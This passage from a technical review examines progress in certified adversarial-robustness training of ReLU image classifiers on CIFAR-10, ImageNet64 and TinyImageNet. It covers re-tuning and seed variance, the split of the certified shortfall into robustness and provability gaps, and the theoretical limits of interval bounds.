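Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos retrained networks with settings from earlier papers to check whether their own code explained the gains. The results were close to the published ones wherever the verification was comparable, so the settings seem to matter more than the code here. They also released the 145 networks on their final Pareto fronts (*Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*, 2026), so others can repeat the verification.

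At 2/255, the hybrid methods remain clearly ahead. Only SABR and MTL-IBP networks appear on the combined front of all four methods. SABR mostly does better at high clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP reaches the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. Both improved on their original results. One SABR network reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, up from 79.24% and 62.84%.

At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy is 0.39 points higher than IBP's, but IBP does best where clean accuracy is highest. On MNIST at 0.3, re-tuned IBP certified 94.00% of images, compared with 93.98% for AD-CERT and 93.73% for re-tuned MTL-IBP.

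The ranking at 8/255 may partly reflect how Kaulen and colleagues set up the searches. They let IBP, but not SABR or MTL-IBP, mix in the ordinary loss on unaltered images, which could explain IBP's lead at high clean accuracy. They also capped SABR's box size λ at 0.5, although both earlier groups had used 0.7 at this radius. The SABR network with the highest certified accuracy was trained at that cap, and its 34.96% is below the 35.34% that Mao and colleagues reached. A wider search might therefore put the hybrid methods slightly further ahead. A large lead is unlikely, because CTBench used the larger λ and found almost no advantage in certified accuracy.

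### Tuning on the test set

Both groups tuned on the test images, as most earlier papers had done. Trying more settings raises the chance of finding one that happens to suit those images.

Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images held out for tuning, and used the test images only for the final evaluation. The resulting fronts were strictly worse for all four methods at 2/255, and worse almost everywhere at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these networks do on new images.

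Some of the drop may occur because holding out images for tuning leaves fewer for training. The drop does not necessarily change the ranking of the methods, since all of them benefit from tuning on the test set, although this gives an advantage to whichever method has been tuned the longest. The drop matters more for the absolute level of accuracy. A certified accuracy of 65% on CIFAR-10 probably overstates what the same procedure would achieve on new photographs.

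### How much of the rise comes from new methods?

Zhang and colleagues published a certified accuracy of 53.97% for CROWN-IBP at 2/255 in 2019. AD-CERT reached 65.08% in 2026, an increase of 11.11 points. The results above allow a rough division of that increase:

| Result at 2/255 | Certified accuracy (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP as published, linear bound | 53.97 | – |
| CROWN-IBP in CTBench, linear bound | 54.86 | +0.89 |
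| The same CTBench network, complete verifier | 57.11 | +2.25 |
| CROWN-IBP re-tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 60.94 | +3.83 |
| AD-CERT | 65.08 | +4.14 |

About 7 of the 11 points, or 63%, therefore disappear when CROWN-IBP uses the same network, a complete verifier and a thorough search. In this comparison, hybrid training and distillation account for at most the remaining 4 points.

Tuning accounts for only part of those 7 points. At least 2 come from the verifier. CTBench's CROWN-IBP also includes the weight initialization, penalties and fuller batch normalization that Shi and colleagues introduced in 2021. These were real advances in training, even though they did not change the bound.

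The sum also treats the two methods unequally, because AD-CERT never had a 300-trial search. Melis and colleagues built it on CTBench's code and verified it with αβ-CROWN, but in separate runs from those of Kaulen and colleagues. Results may differ slightly between verification runs, as Melis and colleagues list certified accuracies of both 65.08% and 65.20% for AD-CERT networks with identical clean accuracy. A fairer comparison uses only networks from the same search, where MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy is 3.67 points above CROWN-IBP's, close to the 4.14 points in the table.

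Even that search may have favoured CROWN-IBP, because it ranked networks by incomplete verification, which is a poor guide to the final result for hybrid networks. Along the fronts at 2/255, the rank correlation between incomplete and complete verification was 0.85 for CROWN-IBP but only 0.33 for MTL-IBP. The search could therefore have missed better MTL-IBP networks, although both correlations are imprecise because each comes from about ten networks.

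The answer also depends on the baseline. Shi and colleagues' IBP certified 52.85%, and neither group could tune IBP beyond 55.99%. Better tuning and verification therefore account for only about 3 of the 12 points between Shi and colleagues' result and AD-CERT. CROWN-IBP is the more demanding baseline because it turned out to be the best of the older methods at this radius.

More importantly, this calculation ignores clean accuracy. CROWN-IBP reaches 60.94% certified accuracy at 76.33% clean accuracy, but only 54.13% at 79.49% clean accuracy. An MTL-IBP network from the same search reaches 64.54% certified accuracy at 79.87% clean accuracy, a lead of more than 10 points at almost the same clean accuracy. At about 60% certified accuracy, SABR has 83.10% clean accuracy and CROWN-IBP has 76.78%. The new methods raised the highest certified accuracy by about 4 points, but they greatly reduced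 the loss of clean accuracy needed to get near it.

The reported gain is much smaller at 8/255. Certified accuracy rose by 0.87 points, from Shi and colleagues' 34.97% for IBP to AD-CERT's 35.84%. Re-tuning IBP raises its result to 35.35%, which accounts for 0.38 points of that gain.

### How much do results vary between seeds?

A random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training images. Le and Cao (2026) argue in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* that certified robustness varies enough between seeds to undermine most of the progress reported in this field.

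One study trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds, stopping each one once it reached 99.4% clean accuracy. It then ran αβ-CROWN on 100 test images for up to five minutes each. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, but certified accuracy at a radius of 0.007 averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On a dataset of Mars photographs for recognizing frost, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points.

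Le and Cao compared these figures with the largest improvements in 11 papers on certified robustness, including those on CROWN-IBP, COLT and SABR. The improvements ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and all were smaller than the largest standard deviation on either dataset. None of the papers gave confidence intervals.

The comparison does not carry over to certified training. Le and Cao trained their networks with ordinary cross-entropy, which does nothing to make a network verifiable, so how easy the network is to verify depends largely on chance. They also chose radii at which certified accuracy was falling steeply. On MNIST, the mean dropped from 81.6% to 22.3% as the radius rose from 0.006 to 0.008. A network that is slightly easier to verify than another will score far higher in that range.

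Certified training includes the bounds in the loss, and its results vary far less. CTBench reports standard deviations over three seeds of 0.05 to 0.21 points on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, and 0.09 to 0.68 points on CIFAR-10. That MNIST radius is more than 40 times the one at which Le and Cao found their largest spread. Kaulen and colleagues found a maximum of about 0.5 points. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread, but it is implausible that the estimate is wrong by enough to support Le and Cao's conclusion. The hybrid methods' lead of roughly 8 points over IBP at 2/255 is many times larger than this variation.

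Their advice to report confidence intervals still holds, because recent gains are small too. AD-CERT beats CC-Dist's published result at 2/255 by 0.48 points. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.37 points, as MTL-IBP's did in CTBench, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.52. The lead could easily be chance, and Melis and colleagues did not repeat AD-CERT with other seeds at that radius.

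At radius 8/255, Melis and colleagues report certified accuracies of 35.84% and 35.60% for two AD-CERT networks, compared with a mean of 34.99% for IBP in CTBench. The differences, 0.85 and 0.61 points, are two to three times the IBP runs' standard deviation of 0.28 points. So some of the progress at this radius is probably real, but it amounts to fewer than 100 more certified images in 10,000.

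## Is the gap on CIFAR-10 closing?

Since 2018, certified training has closed more than a third of the gap to standard training at 2/255, but only about 6% of it at 8/255. The gap here is the difference between certified accuracy and the clean accuracy of a standard CNN7. Certified training compares less favourably with the best networks of any size, because adversarial training has improved much faster.

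### The record from 2018 to 2026

The table lists the main published results, most of them from single networks, and two re-tuned results. The IBP figures come from the 2019 version of the paper. The table leaves out COLT's weak result at 8/255.

| Year | Method | Clean, 2/255 (%) | Certified, 2/255 (%) | Clean, 8/255 (%) | Certified, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Wong and colleagues | 68.28 | 53.89 | 28.67 | 21.78 |
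| 2018 | IBP | 70.16 | 50.02 | 49.49 | 32.04 |
| 2019 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 | 53.97 | 45.98 | 33.06 |
| 2020 | COLT | 78.4 | 60.5 | – | – |
| 2021 | IBP with better training | 66.84 | 52.85 | 48.94 | 34.97 |
| 2022 | SABR | 79.24 | 62.84 | 52.38 | 35.13 |
| 2023 | STAPS | 79.76 | 62.98 | 52.82 | 34.65 |
| 2023 | CC-IBP | 80.09 | 63.78 | 53.71 | 35.27 |
| 2023 | MTL-IBP | 80.11 | 63.24 | 53.35 | 35.44 |
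| 2025 | MTL-IBP, re-tuned by Mao and colleagues | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| 2026 | CC-Dist | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| 2026 | SABR, re-tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 81.96 | 64.11 | 54.93 | 34.96 |

Later papers do not always agree on the CROWN-IBP row. The figures at 2/255 come from Zhang and colleagues, but Mao and colleagues credit them to Xu and colleagues, who reached 46.29% clean and 33.38% certified accuracy at 8/255. De Palma's summary of the literature pairs the certified accuracy of 53.97% with the 67.60% clean accuracy of a different network.

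AD-CERT dates from June 2026 and still appears to hold the record for certified accuracy among ReLU networks at both radii.

### The three gaps in 2018 and 2026

The next table compares IBP and AD-CERT with the same CNN7 baselines. These are the 91.27% clean accuracy from standard training and the best accuracy under attack, which is 73.62% at 2/255 and 42.48% at 8/255.

| Gap (points) | IBP, 2/255 | AD-CERT, 2/255 | IBP, 8/255 | AD-CERT, 8/255 |
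|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy cost | 21.11 | 12.06 | 41.78 | 37.58 |
| Certified shortfall | 41.25 | 26.19 | 59.23 | 55.43 |
| Provability gap | 23.60 | 8.54 | 10.44 | 6.64 |

Certified accuracy rose by 15.06 points at 2/255 and 3.80 points at 8/255. With fixed baselines, the certified shortfall and the provability gap both shrink by the same amounts.

At 2/255, the percentage reduction in the shortfall depends on the starting point, because IBP did not hold the record in 2018. Measured from the 53.89% of Wong and colleagues, certified accuracy rose by 11.19 points, and the shortfall fell from 37.38 to 26.19 points. This is a 30% reduction, compared with 37% when measured from IBP.

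### The case that the gap is closing

At 2/255, clean and certified accuracy have both risen. The re-tuned SABR network in the last row of the record has 11.80 points more clean accuracy and 14.09 points more certified accuracy than the 2018 IBP network. Its clean accuracy is 9.31 points below that of standard training, less than half of IBP's 21.11-point gap.

Another SABR network from the same search certifies fewer images (60.03%) but loses less clean accuracy (8.17 points). In 2018, no method certified that many images, whatever its clean accuracy.

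Progress at this radius has also continued into 2026, with CC-Dist's well-replicated gains over CC-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues conclude from their searches that gains at small radii have been larger than researchers assumed, especially in clean accuracy.

Clean accuracy has risen even at 8/255. CC-Dist has 6.19 points more clean accuracy than the 2021 IBP network and slightly higher certified accuracy. However, re-tuning IBP accounts for more than half of the gain in clean accuracy. A re-tuned IBP network reaches 52.59% clean and 35.09% certified accuracy, 2.54 and 0.43 points below CC-Dist.

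### The case for a plateau

Certified accuracy at 8/255 rose by 2.93 points between the IBP networks of 2018 and 2021, and by 0.87 points over the next five years. If the certified shortfall kept shrinking at the later rate, it would still be above 50 points in 2050.

Quite different training losses also lead to almost the same certified accuracy. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, IBP and the four hybrid methods ended within 0.3 points of one another, although their clean accuracies ranged from 48.51% to 54.28%. The 300-trial searches by Kaulen and colleagues did not change this. If closing the gap only took a better loss, at least one of these methods should have done clearly better than the others.

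Better verifiers cannot help much either. Melis and colleagues report that the AD-CERT network withstood attack on 36.69% of the images, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.85 points to its certified accuracy. The IBP network of 2018 withstood attack on 34.77%. That earlier test used a weaker attack, so the real improvement is probably somewhat larger than 1.92 points, but it is still small.

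Growth in certified accuracy has also slowed at 2/255. The record rose by 6.61 points from 2018 to COLT in 2020, and by 4.58 points in the six years since. Only 2.24 of those 4.58 points came after SABR in 2022.

The evidence for a plateau is strong for the ReLU networks in the record. However, the plateau may apply only to ReLU networks trained with interval bounds, since SortNet, which uses a different architecture, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255.

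The arguments that the CIFAR-10 gap is closing and that it has plateaued are compatible because they rely on different results. The argument that it is closing rests on clean and certified accuracy at 2/255 and, more weakly, on clean accuracy at 8/255. The argument for a plateau rests mainly on certified accuracy at 8/255.

### How much of the shortfall comes from needing a proof?

Adversarial training helps separate the accuracy lost in making a network robust from the accuracy lost in proving that it is. The table starts with a standard CNN7 and ends with the certified accuracy of AD-CERT, with the accuracy lost at each step in brackets.

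| Measure, all for CNN7 | 2/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, standard training | 91.27 | 91.27 |
| Best accuracy under attack, any training | 73.62 (−17.65) | 42.48 (−48.79) |
| AD-CERT's accuracy under attack | 68.39 (−5.23) | 36.69 (−5.79) |
| AD-CERT's certified accuracy | 65.08 (−3.31) | 35.84 (−0.85) |

At 8/255, the certified shortfall is 55.43 points, of which 48.79 (88%) would remain even if no proof were required. The other 6.64 points are the provability gap. Most of that gap arises because certified training produces a less robust network than adversarial training does, and very little comes from the verifier. At 2/255, the need for a proof accounts for about a third of the shortfall.

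The adversarially trained CNN7 teachers of De Palma and of Melis and colleagues reached 41.62% and 41.99%, so the 42.48% does not depend on a single training run. But the split is approximate, because attacks can miss vulnerable images. Better adversarial training could also raise the 42.48%, and more of the shortfall would then count as a provability problem.

For clean accuracy, the split is reversed, and most of the loss comes from making the network's robustness provable. At 8/255, the best adversarially trained CNN7 has a clean accuracy of 78.95%, and AD-CERT's is 25.26 points lower. That difference is about two thirds of AD-CERT's total loss in clean accuracy. At 2/255 the share is higher, at 9.97 of 12.06 points, measured against an adversarially trained network from the same benchmark with 89.18% clean accuracy.

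Certified training at 8/255 thus gives up a lot of clean accuracy but relatively little robustness. The adversarially trained network classifies 36.47% of the test images correctly without an attack but misclassifies them under attack. For AD-CERT, the figure is 17.00%. This 19.47-point difference accounts for most of the 25.26 points of lost clean accuracy. Losing these correct answers matters little to someone who expects every image to be attacked, but a great deal to someone who expects attacks to be rare.

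### What changes with a different baseline?

CNN7 is small by current standards, and larger networks have reached much higher accuracy. The best standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 99.50%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares robust networks with standard ones. This is only slightly higher than the 99.37% reached by the best network of 2019.

RobustBench is the usual reference for accuracy under attack. This public leaderboard tests networks with AutoAttack and lowers a network's score if someone finds a stronger attack. The leading network at 8/255 has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it with 300 million additional images from a generative model (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024).

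Bunzel instead ranks a modified version of this network first, at 75.28%, but a stronger attack has since reduced that score to 73.10%. In October 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review of a different family of robust networks, still called the original network the state of the art.

The next table shows how each gap at 8/255 changed between IBP in 2018 and AD-CERT in 2026, measured against three baselines. The second row compares each certified network with the standard network from its own study or, for AD-CERT, from the benchmark it builds on. The third row uses the best network of any kind at the time, with the 2019 figure as the earlier standard accuracy. The dash means there is no sound early baseline, because the adversarially trained network in the IBP study was unusually weak.

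| Baseline at 8/255 | Accuracy cost (points) | Certified shortfall (points) | Provability gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same CNN7 in both years | 41.78 → 37.58 | 59.23 → 55.43 | 10.44 → 6.64 |
| Each study's own standard network | 33.85 → 37.58 | 51.30 → 55.43 | – |
| Best network of any kind | 49.88 → 45.81 | 67.33 → 63.66 | 12.00 → 37.87 |

The gap has widened by about 4 points when measured against each study's own baseline. Gowal and colleagues' standard network had a clean accuracy of only 83.34%, and standard training has since gained more on these benchmark networks than certified training has. But 83.34% was low even in 2018. RobustBench lists an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues with a clean accuracy of 87.14%. The widening is therefore due more to the weak early baseline than to certified training.

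The evidence that the provability gap in the last row has widened is much stronger. Mądry and colleagues' network withstood attack on 44.04% of the images, 12 points more than IBP certified. By the end of 2019, the best adversarially trained network had reached 59.53%, more than 26 points above CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy. The gap is now almost 38 points. Since 2018, the best accuracy under attack has risen by 29.67 points, nearly eight times as much as certified accuracy.

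Provability also becomes the larger part of AD-CERT's certified shortfall when the baseline is the best networks of any kind. It accounts for 37.87 points, or 59%, and robustness for 25.79. With CNN7 as the baseline, provability accounted for only 12%.

Much of that difference comes from better and larger networks, more data and more computation. One way to separate these is to look at a network of similar size to CNN7. RobustBench lists a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, that withstands attack on 52.48% of the images without any additional training data. This allows a rough division of the 37.87 points:

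- 6.64 points separate AD-CERT from the best adversarially trained CNN7.
- 10.00 points separate that CNN7 from the ResNet-18, and come from a better architecture or training method at a similar size.
- 21.23 points separate the ResNet-18 from the leading network, and come mainly from a much larger network, generated images and more computation.

*Lipschitz Thinking* puts the training of the leading network at more than 10^21 arithmetic operations, which would take a processor about 116 days at a sustained 10^14 operations per second. De Palma's shortest training runs on CIFAR-10 took only about five hours on one GPU.

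CNN7 is the better baseline for judging a training method, because it keeps the network the same. Someone deciding whether to insist on a certificate would instead compare AD-CERT with the best available networks. AD-CERT is 45.81 points below the best standard accuracy, while the leading robust network is 5.82 points below it. With 36.69% accuracy under attack, AD-CERT would rank 88th on a leaderboard of 99 networks. The only network listed there with a certified accuracy, an early CROWN-IBP network, ranks 92nd.

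However, a standard accuracy of 99.50% is too strict a target for robust accuracy at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the attacked images that fooled their network. They estimate that human accuracy also levels off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer match their original labels. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is about 54 points below 90%, compared with 64 points below 99.50%.

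Measured against the best standard accuracy at 2/255, AD-CERT's accuracy cost rises from 12.06 to 20.29 points and its certified shortfall from 26.19 to 34.42. The shortfall has still narrowed by about 15 points since IBP, because the best standard accuracy has barely changed. The provability gap is less certain, since RobustBench has no ranking at this radius. Its leading network at 8/255 withstands attack on 73.71% of the images, and it should do at least as well at 2/255, because every change within 2/255 is also within 8/255. It can do no better than its clean accuracy, 93.68%. AD-CERT's provability gap would then be between 8.63 and 28.60 points. The lower end is close to the gap for CNN7, but the upper end is more than three times as large.

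These comparisons are between proved results and results that a better attack could still lower. On RobustBench, one network's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers attacked it with images that had fooled a related network. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is far lower, but no attack within the radius can reduce it.

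## What does the record on ImageNet show?

Certified accuracy on ImageNet has more than doubled since 2018, and new methods were still raising it in 2026. But these results are for photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and a radius of only 1/255, and the best is still about 14% on all 1,000 classes and about 31% on the 200 classes of TinyImageNet. On TinyImageNet, the clean accuracy of certified networks is within a few points of what the same network reaches with standard training, partly because that network does poorly there however it is trained.

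### Small pictures and a small radius

ImageNet classifiers usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 values each. ImageNet64 and TinyImageNet images have 12,288 values, four times as many as CIFAR-10 images. Every ImageNet result in De Palma's comparison of published methods is for the smaller images. A December 2026 search of preprints also found no deterministic L-infinity certificate at full resolution, though it may have missed one. Other kinds of certificate exist for full-size ImageNet, mainly against changes measured by Euclidean length.

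In principle, a certificate for the small picture can cover the original photograph. If a program shrinks the photograph by averaging blocks of pixels, changing every original pixel by at most 1/255 changes each average by at most 1/255, so the small picture stays inside the certified ball. But the classifier receives only the small picture, so its accuracy stays at the level of ImageNet64. No certified network yet uses the extra detail in the original.

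The ImageNet results use a radius of 1/255, which is a single brightness level and half of 2/255, the smaller of the two usual radii on CIFAR-10. ImageNet therefore has no results comparable to those at 8/255, where progress on CIFAR-10 has been slowest.

### ImageNet64 from 2018 to 2026

Gowal and colleagues trained the first certified network on ImageNet64, a WideResNet-10-10 with 8 million parameters. With standard training, it classified 51.16% of the images correctly. Adversarial training lowered this only to 48.48%, and the network classified 29.97% correctly under a PGD attack. With IBP, clean accuracy was 15.96%, accuracy under attack was 9.12% and certified accuracy was 6.13%, compared with 0.1% for a network that always predicts the same class.

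The table shows the main results since then. The last two rows are means over six training runs, and the others are single networks.

| Year | Method | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | IBP | WideResNet | 15.96 | 6.13 |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | WideResNet | 16.23 | 8.73 |
| 2022 | SortNet | SortNet | 14.79 | 9.54 |
| 2023 | SABR, run by De Palma and colleagues | CNN7 | 20.33 | 12.39 |
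| 2023 | Exp-IBP | CNN7 | 22.73 | 13.30 |
| 2026 | CC-IBP, re-tuned | CNN7, wider | 26.41 | 13.56 |
| 2026 | CC-Dist | CNN7, wider | 28.62 | 14.12 |

From the first row to the last, certified accuracy rose by 7.99 points and clean accuracy by 12.66, but the network, the verifier and the test images all changed. Gowal and colleagues used interval bounds alone, because a complete solver was too slow for their network, and tested on 10,000 images. De Palma used branch and bound for up to 600 seconds per image and tested on 50,000. The 2018 network withstood attack on 9.12% of its test images, so even a perfect verifier could not have certified more than that. If the two sets of test images are about equally hard, at least 5 of the 8 points come from better networks rather than better verification.

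Nine-tenths of the gain in certified accuracy came by 2023, while clean accuracy changed little until hybrid methods arrived and has kept rising since. Between Exp-IBP and CC-Dist, clean accuracy rose by 5.89 points and certified accuracy by 0.82 points.

Much of that last step came from tuning. De Palma found that the earlier CC-IBP experiments had given the interval bounds too much weight on ImageNet64, so he cut the coefficient α from 0.05 to 0.005. He also widened the second-to-last layer from 512 neurons to 1,024. With these changes, CC-IBP had 3.68 points more clean accuracy than Exp-IBP even without a teacher. Distillation added another 2.21 points of clean accuracy and 0.56 points of certified accuracy. Both gains from distillation are larger than the spread between runs, but here too he tuned on the test images.

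Relative to the 2018 WideResNet's 51.16%, the loss in accuracy fell from 35.20 to 22.54 points, and the shortfall in certified accuracy fell from 45.03 to 37.04 points. Eight years of work have closed about 18% of that shortfall. This figure is rough because the baseline comes from a different network. An adversarially trained CNN7 reached 40.30% clean accuracy, so CNN7's maximum accuracy may be lower than the WideResNet's.

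CC-Dist also certifies only about half of the ImageNet64 images that it classifies correctly, compared with 79% on CIFAR-10 at twice the radius. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet64 is 14.50 points below its clean accuracy. Images on which an attack succeeds account for 10.27 of those points, and images that withstand the attack but are not certified account for the other 4.23.

### TinyImageNet from 2020 to 2026

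The rise has been steeper on TinyImageNet. Kaulen and colleagues produced the two re-tuned 2026 results in the table, and the CC-Dist row is again a mean over six runs.

| Year | Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 25.62 | 17.93 |
| 2021 | IBP with better training | 25.92 | 17.87 |
| 2022 | SABR | 28.85 | 20.46 |
| 2023 | SABR, run by De Palma and colleagues | 38.68 | 25.85 |
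| 2023 | MTL-IBP | 37.56 | 26.09 |
| 2025 | MTL-IBP, re-tuned by Mao and colleagues | 35.97 | 27.73 |
| 2026 | CC-Dist | 43.86 | 27.61 |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | 40.06 | 28.19 |
| 2026 | SABR, re-tuned | 42.10 | 27.42 |
| 2026 | MTL-IBP, re-tuned | 39.75 | 30.67 |

Kaulen and colleagues credit the first row of the table to Xu and colleagues, whose own best network, a WideResNet, had 27.82% clean and 15.86% certified accuracy. The figures in that row probably come from a later rerun.

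Tuning has mattered a lot on this dataset. With the same training loss, SABR's certified accuracy was 5.39 points higher in De Palma and colleagues' experiments than in its original paper a year earlier, and its clean accuracy was almost 10 points higher. Another SABR network, from the 2026 searches, reached a certified accuracy of 28.86%. MTL-IBP gained 4.58 points between 2023 and 2026, also with an unchanged loss. Kaulen and colleagues attribute its improvement mainly to a smaller α and different radii for training and for the attack.

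But tuning did much less for the older methods. Kaulen and colleagues' best re-tuned networks reach a certified accuracy of 21.60% with IBP and 22.20% with CROWN-IBP. MTL-IBP therefore leads CROWN-IBP by 8.47 points, more than twice its lead on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. About two-thirds of the 12.74-point difference between the first and last rows of the table remains after CROWN-IBP is tuned with the same kind of search. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, better tuning and verification of CROWN-IBP accounted for most of the rise. The comparison may be slightly unfair to CROWN-IBP, since only the CIFAR-10 searches dropped loss fusion.

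The contribution of distillation is harder to judge. In De Palma's repeated runs, it raised CC-IBP's clean accuracy by 2.55 points and its certified accuracy by 1.16, both more than on CIFAR-10. But when Melis and colleagues ran CC-Dist in their own setup, its certified accuracy was only 23.57%, about 4 points lower than in De Palma's runs, while AD-CERT's was 27.68%. The re-tuned MTL-IBP network beats both methods' published results without a teacher, but neither distillation method has been tuned with as large a search.

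Tuning on the test images has probably inflated the 30.67% record too, but Kaulen and colleagues measured this effect only on CIFAR-10, so its size on TinyImageNet is unknown.

### Has the gap on TinyImageNet nearly closed?

With standard training, CNN7 reaches 47.96% accuracy on TinyImageNet. The standard accuracy of the 2021 IBP network was 22.04 points lower, and that of CC-Dist is 4.10 points lower. The network with the highest certified accuracy is 8.21 points lower in standard accuracy. Its certified accuracy is 17.29 points below the 47.96% from standard training, compared with a gap of 30.09 points in 2021. All of these networks use the CNN7 architecture, so the smaller gaps reflect progress in training.

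The target is also low, since it is CNN7's accuracy on TinyImageNet under standard training. The WideResNet of Gowal and colleagues classified 51.16% of images correctly on ImageNet64, which has images of the same size and five times as many classes. But it had about 1.28 million training images, compared with 100,000 in TinyImageNet. CNN7 has only 500 examples of each class to learn from, and its accuracy seems to be limited more by the data and the architecture than by the demand for robustness. Adversarial training lowers that accuracy by only about a point, to 47.18% for the teacher model of De Palma and 46.78% for that of Melis and colleagues.

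Large vision transformers pretrained on much bigger image collections exceed 90% accuracy on TinyImageNet. Against a 90% baseline, CC-Dist's accuracy loss would be about 46 points instead of 4, and the record network's certified accuracy would fall about 59 points short. Those transformers benefit from additional data and usually from larger images, so most of this difference has nothing to do with certification, but a user who replaces one with a certified network still loses all of it.

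The provability gap also looks small. De Palma's teacher withstood AutoAttack on 34.17% of the images, only 3.50 points above the re-tuned MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy. On these figures, about 80% of the shortfall in certified accuracy comes from the difficulty of being robust at all. But De Palma did not choose this teacher for its own robustness or tune it with a 300-trial search, and a better adversarially trained CNN7 would widen the gap. On ImageNet64, where the teacher withstood attack on 25.34% of the images, the provability gap is already about 11 points.

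### What makes ImageNet harder?

A certificate on ImageNet64 has to show that the correct class scores higher than the 999 others at every point of the ball, compared with 9 others on CIFAR-10. A single class with a close score can prevent certification, and ImageNet has many similar classes, such as breeds of dog.

The number of classes also affects the training loss. If the interval bounds show that the correct class beats every other class by a margin of at least 1, the image is certified however many classes there are. But if all the bounds equal 1, the worst-case cross-entropy is log(1 + 9/e), or 1.46, with ten classes and log(1 + 999/e), or 5.91, with a thousand. To bring the loss below log 2, the bounds would have to rise to 2.2 with ten classes and 6.9 with a thousand. Training with many classes therefore pushes the margins higher even on images that are already certified. Larger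 margins tend to require larger weights, which widen the intervals.

For complete verifiers, the work also grows with the number of classes. De Palma's verifier computes the smallest of all the margins with extra ReLUs at the end of the network. The smaller of two numbers a and b is a − ReLU(a − b), so each comparison takes one ReLU. Ten classes need 8 of them and a thousand classes need 998. To reduce that number, he first removed every rival class that a quick bound could rule out.

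TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 images have four times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images, so the early layers of CNN7 have four times as many neurons, and training has to store bounds for all of them. According to *Reproducing Our NeurIPS 2020 Paper*, the guide to Xu and colleagues' auto_LiRPA software, training with linear bounds fits on two 2017 GPUs for CIFAR-10 but needs four for TinyImageNet, even with loss fusion. De Palma's training runs on ImageNet64 took about four days on a single GPU, compared with about five hours on CIFAR-10.

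Branch and bound runs faster when a GPU can process many subproblems at once. Kaulen and colleagues processed 1,024 at a time for CNN7 on CIFAR-10, but only 16 on TinyImageNet. With the same time limit, a verifier can therefore explore far fewer subproblems on TinyImageNet.

De Palma took roughly 12 days to verify one CC-Dist network on ImageNet64. The network from his first run withstood AutoAttack on 17.87% of the 50,000 images and was certified on 13.96%, which leaves about 1,950 images that were neither broken by the attack nor certified. Running the verifier for the full 600 seconds on each of these would take almost 14 days, so most of the verification time probably goes to images that are never certified.

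The compute required limits what researchers can test. De Palma skipped ImageNet64 when he added distillation to SABR and MTL-IBP. In his 500-image test of adversarially trained networks, the verifier certified none of the ImageNet64 images. CC-Dist certified only 5.6% of those same images, well under half its rate on the full set, so they are unusually hard, and the teacher's certified accuracy on all 50,000 images could be somewhat above zero.

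## What holds certified accuracy down?

There are four main explanations for the low certified accuracy of ReLU networks. The bounds may be too loose, training with them may restrict the weights too much, ReLU networks may be the wrong kind of network, or the data may leave little room for improvement. The evidence is strongest for the restriction on the weights, which accounts for most of the lost clean accuracy. It only partly explains the plateau in certified accuracy at 8/255, where a different kind of network does better. The mathematical limits on the bounds are too narrow to explain the gap, and current CIFAR-10 results are probably well below any limit set by the data.

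### Do the bounds set a limit?

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that interval bounds fail on a dataset of three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2. The network should give a negative output at the outer two points and a positive output at the middle one. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a network can be robust around each of them at every radius below 1. But there is no ReLU network, of any size or shape, for which interval bounds can prove this at every such radius.

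In the proof, the output has to change sign at −1 and 1, and because it is continuous, it must be zero at both points. Mirman and colleagues showed that whenever a ReLU network gives the same output at two points on a line, some interval strictly between them has computed bounds that include this output. So some interval strictly between −1 and 1 has bounds that include zero. This interval lies within some radius below 1 of the middle point, so at that radius interval bounds cannot prove that the output is positive.

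Mirman and colleagues present this result as an explanation of the gap between certified and standard accuracy, but the theorem rules out only a proof that covers every radius up to half the distance between the points. Benchmarks require a proof at one fixed radius, and a suitable network for the three points exists at a radius of 0.99.

That follows from a theorem that Baader, Mirman and Vechev had published in 2020. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, restate it as follows. Take any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, and any tolerance t above zero. Then there is a finite ReLU network whose interval bounds satisfy, for every box in the region:

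true minimum − t ≤ interval lower bound ≤ true minimum + t

The same holds for the upper bound and the true maximum.

Suppose an adversarially trained network is robust on a set of test images, although no verifier can prove it. Its margins are continuous, and over the balls around those images they never fall below some positive value. If t is smaller than that value, the theorem gives another ReLU network whose interval bounds certify the same images. Loose bounds therefore do not limit the certified accuracy that some ReLU network could reach.

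But the theorem does not show that this network is small or that gradient descent can find it. Mirman and colleagues also cite a proof that it is NP-hard to convert an arbitrary network into one that can be verified with interval analysis.

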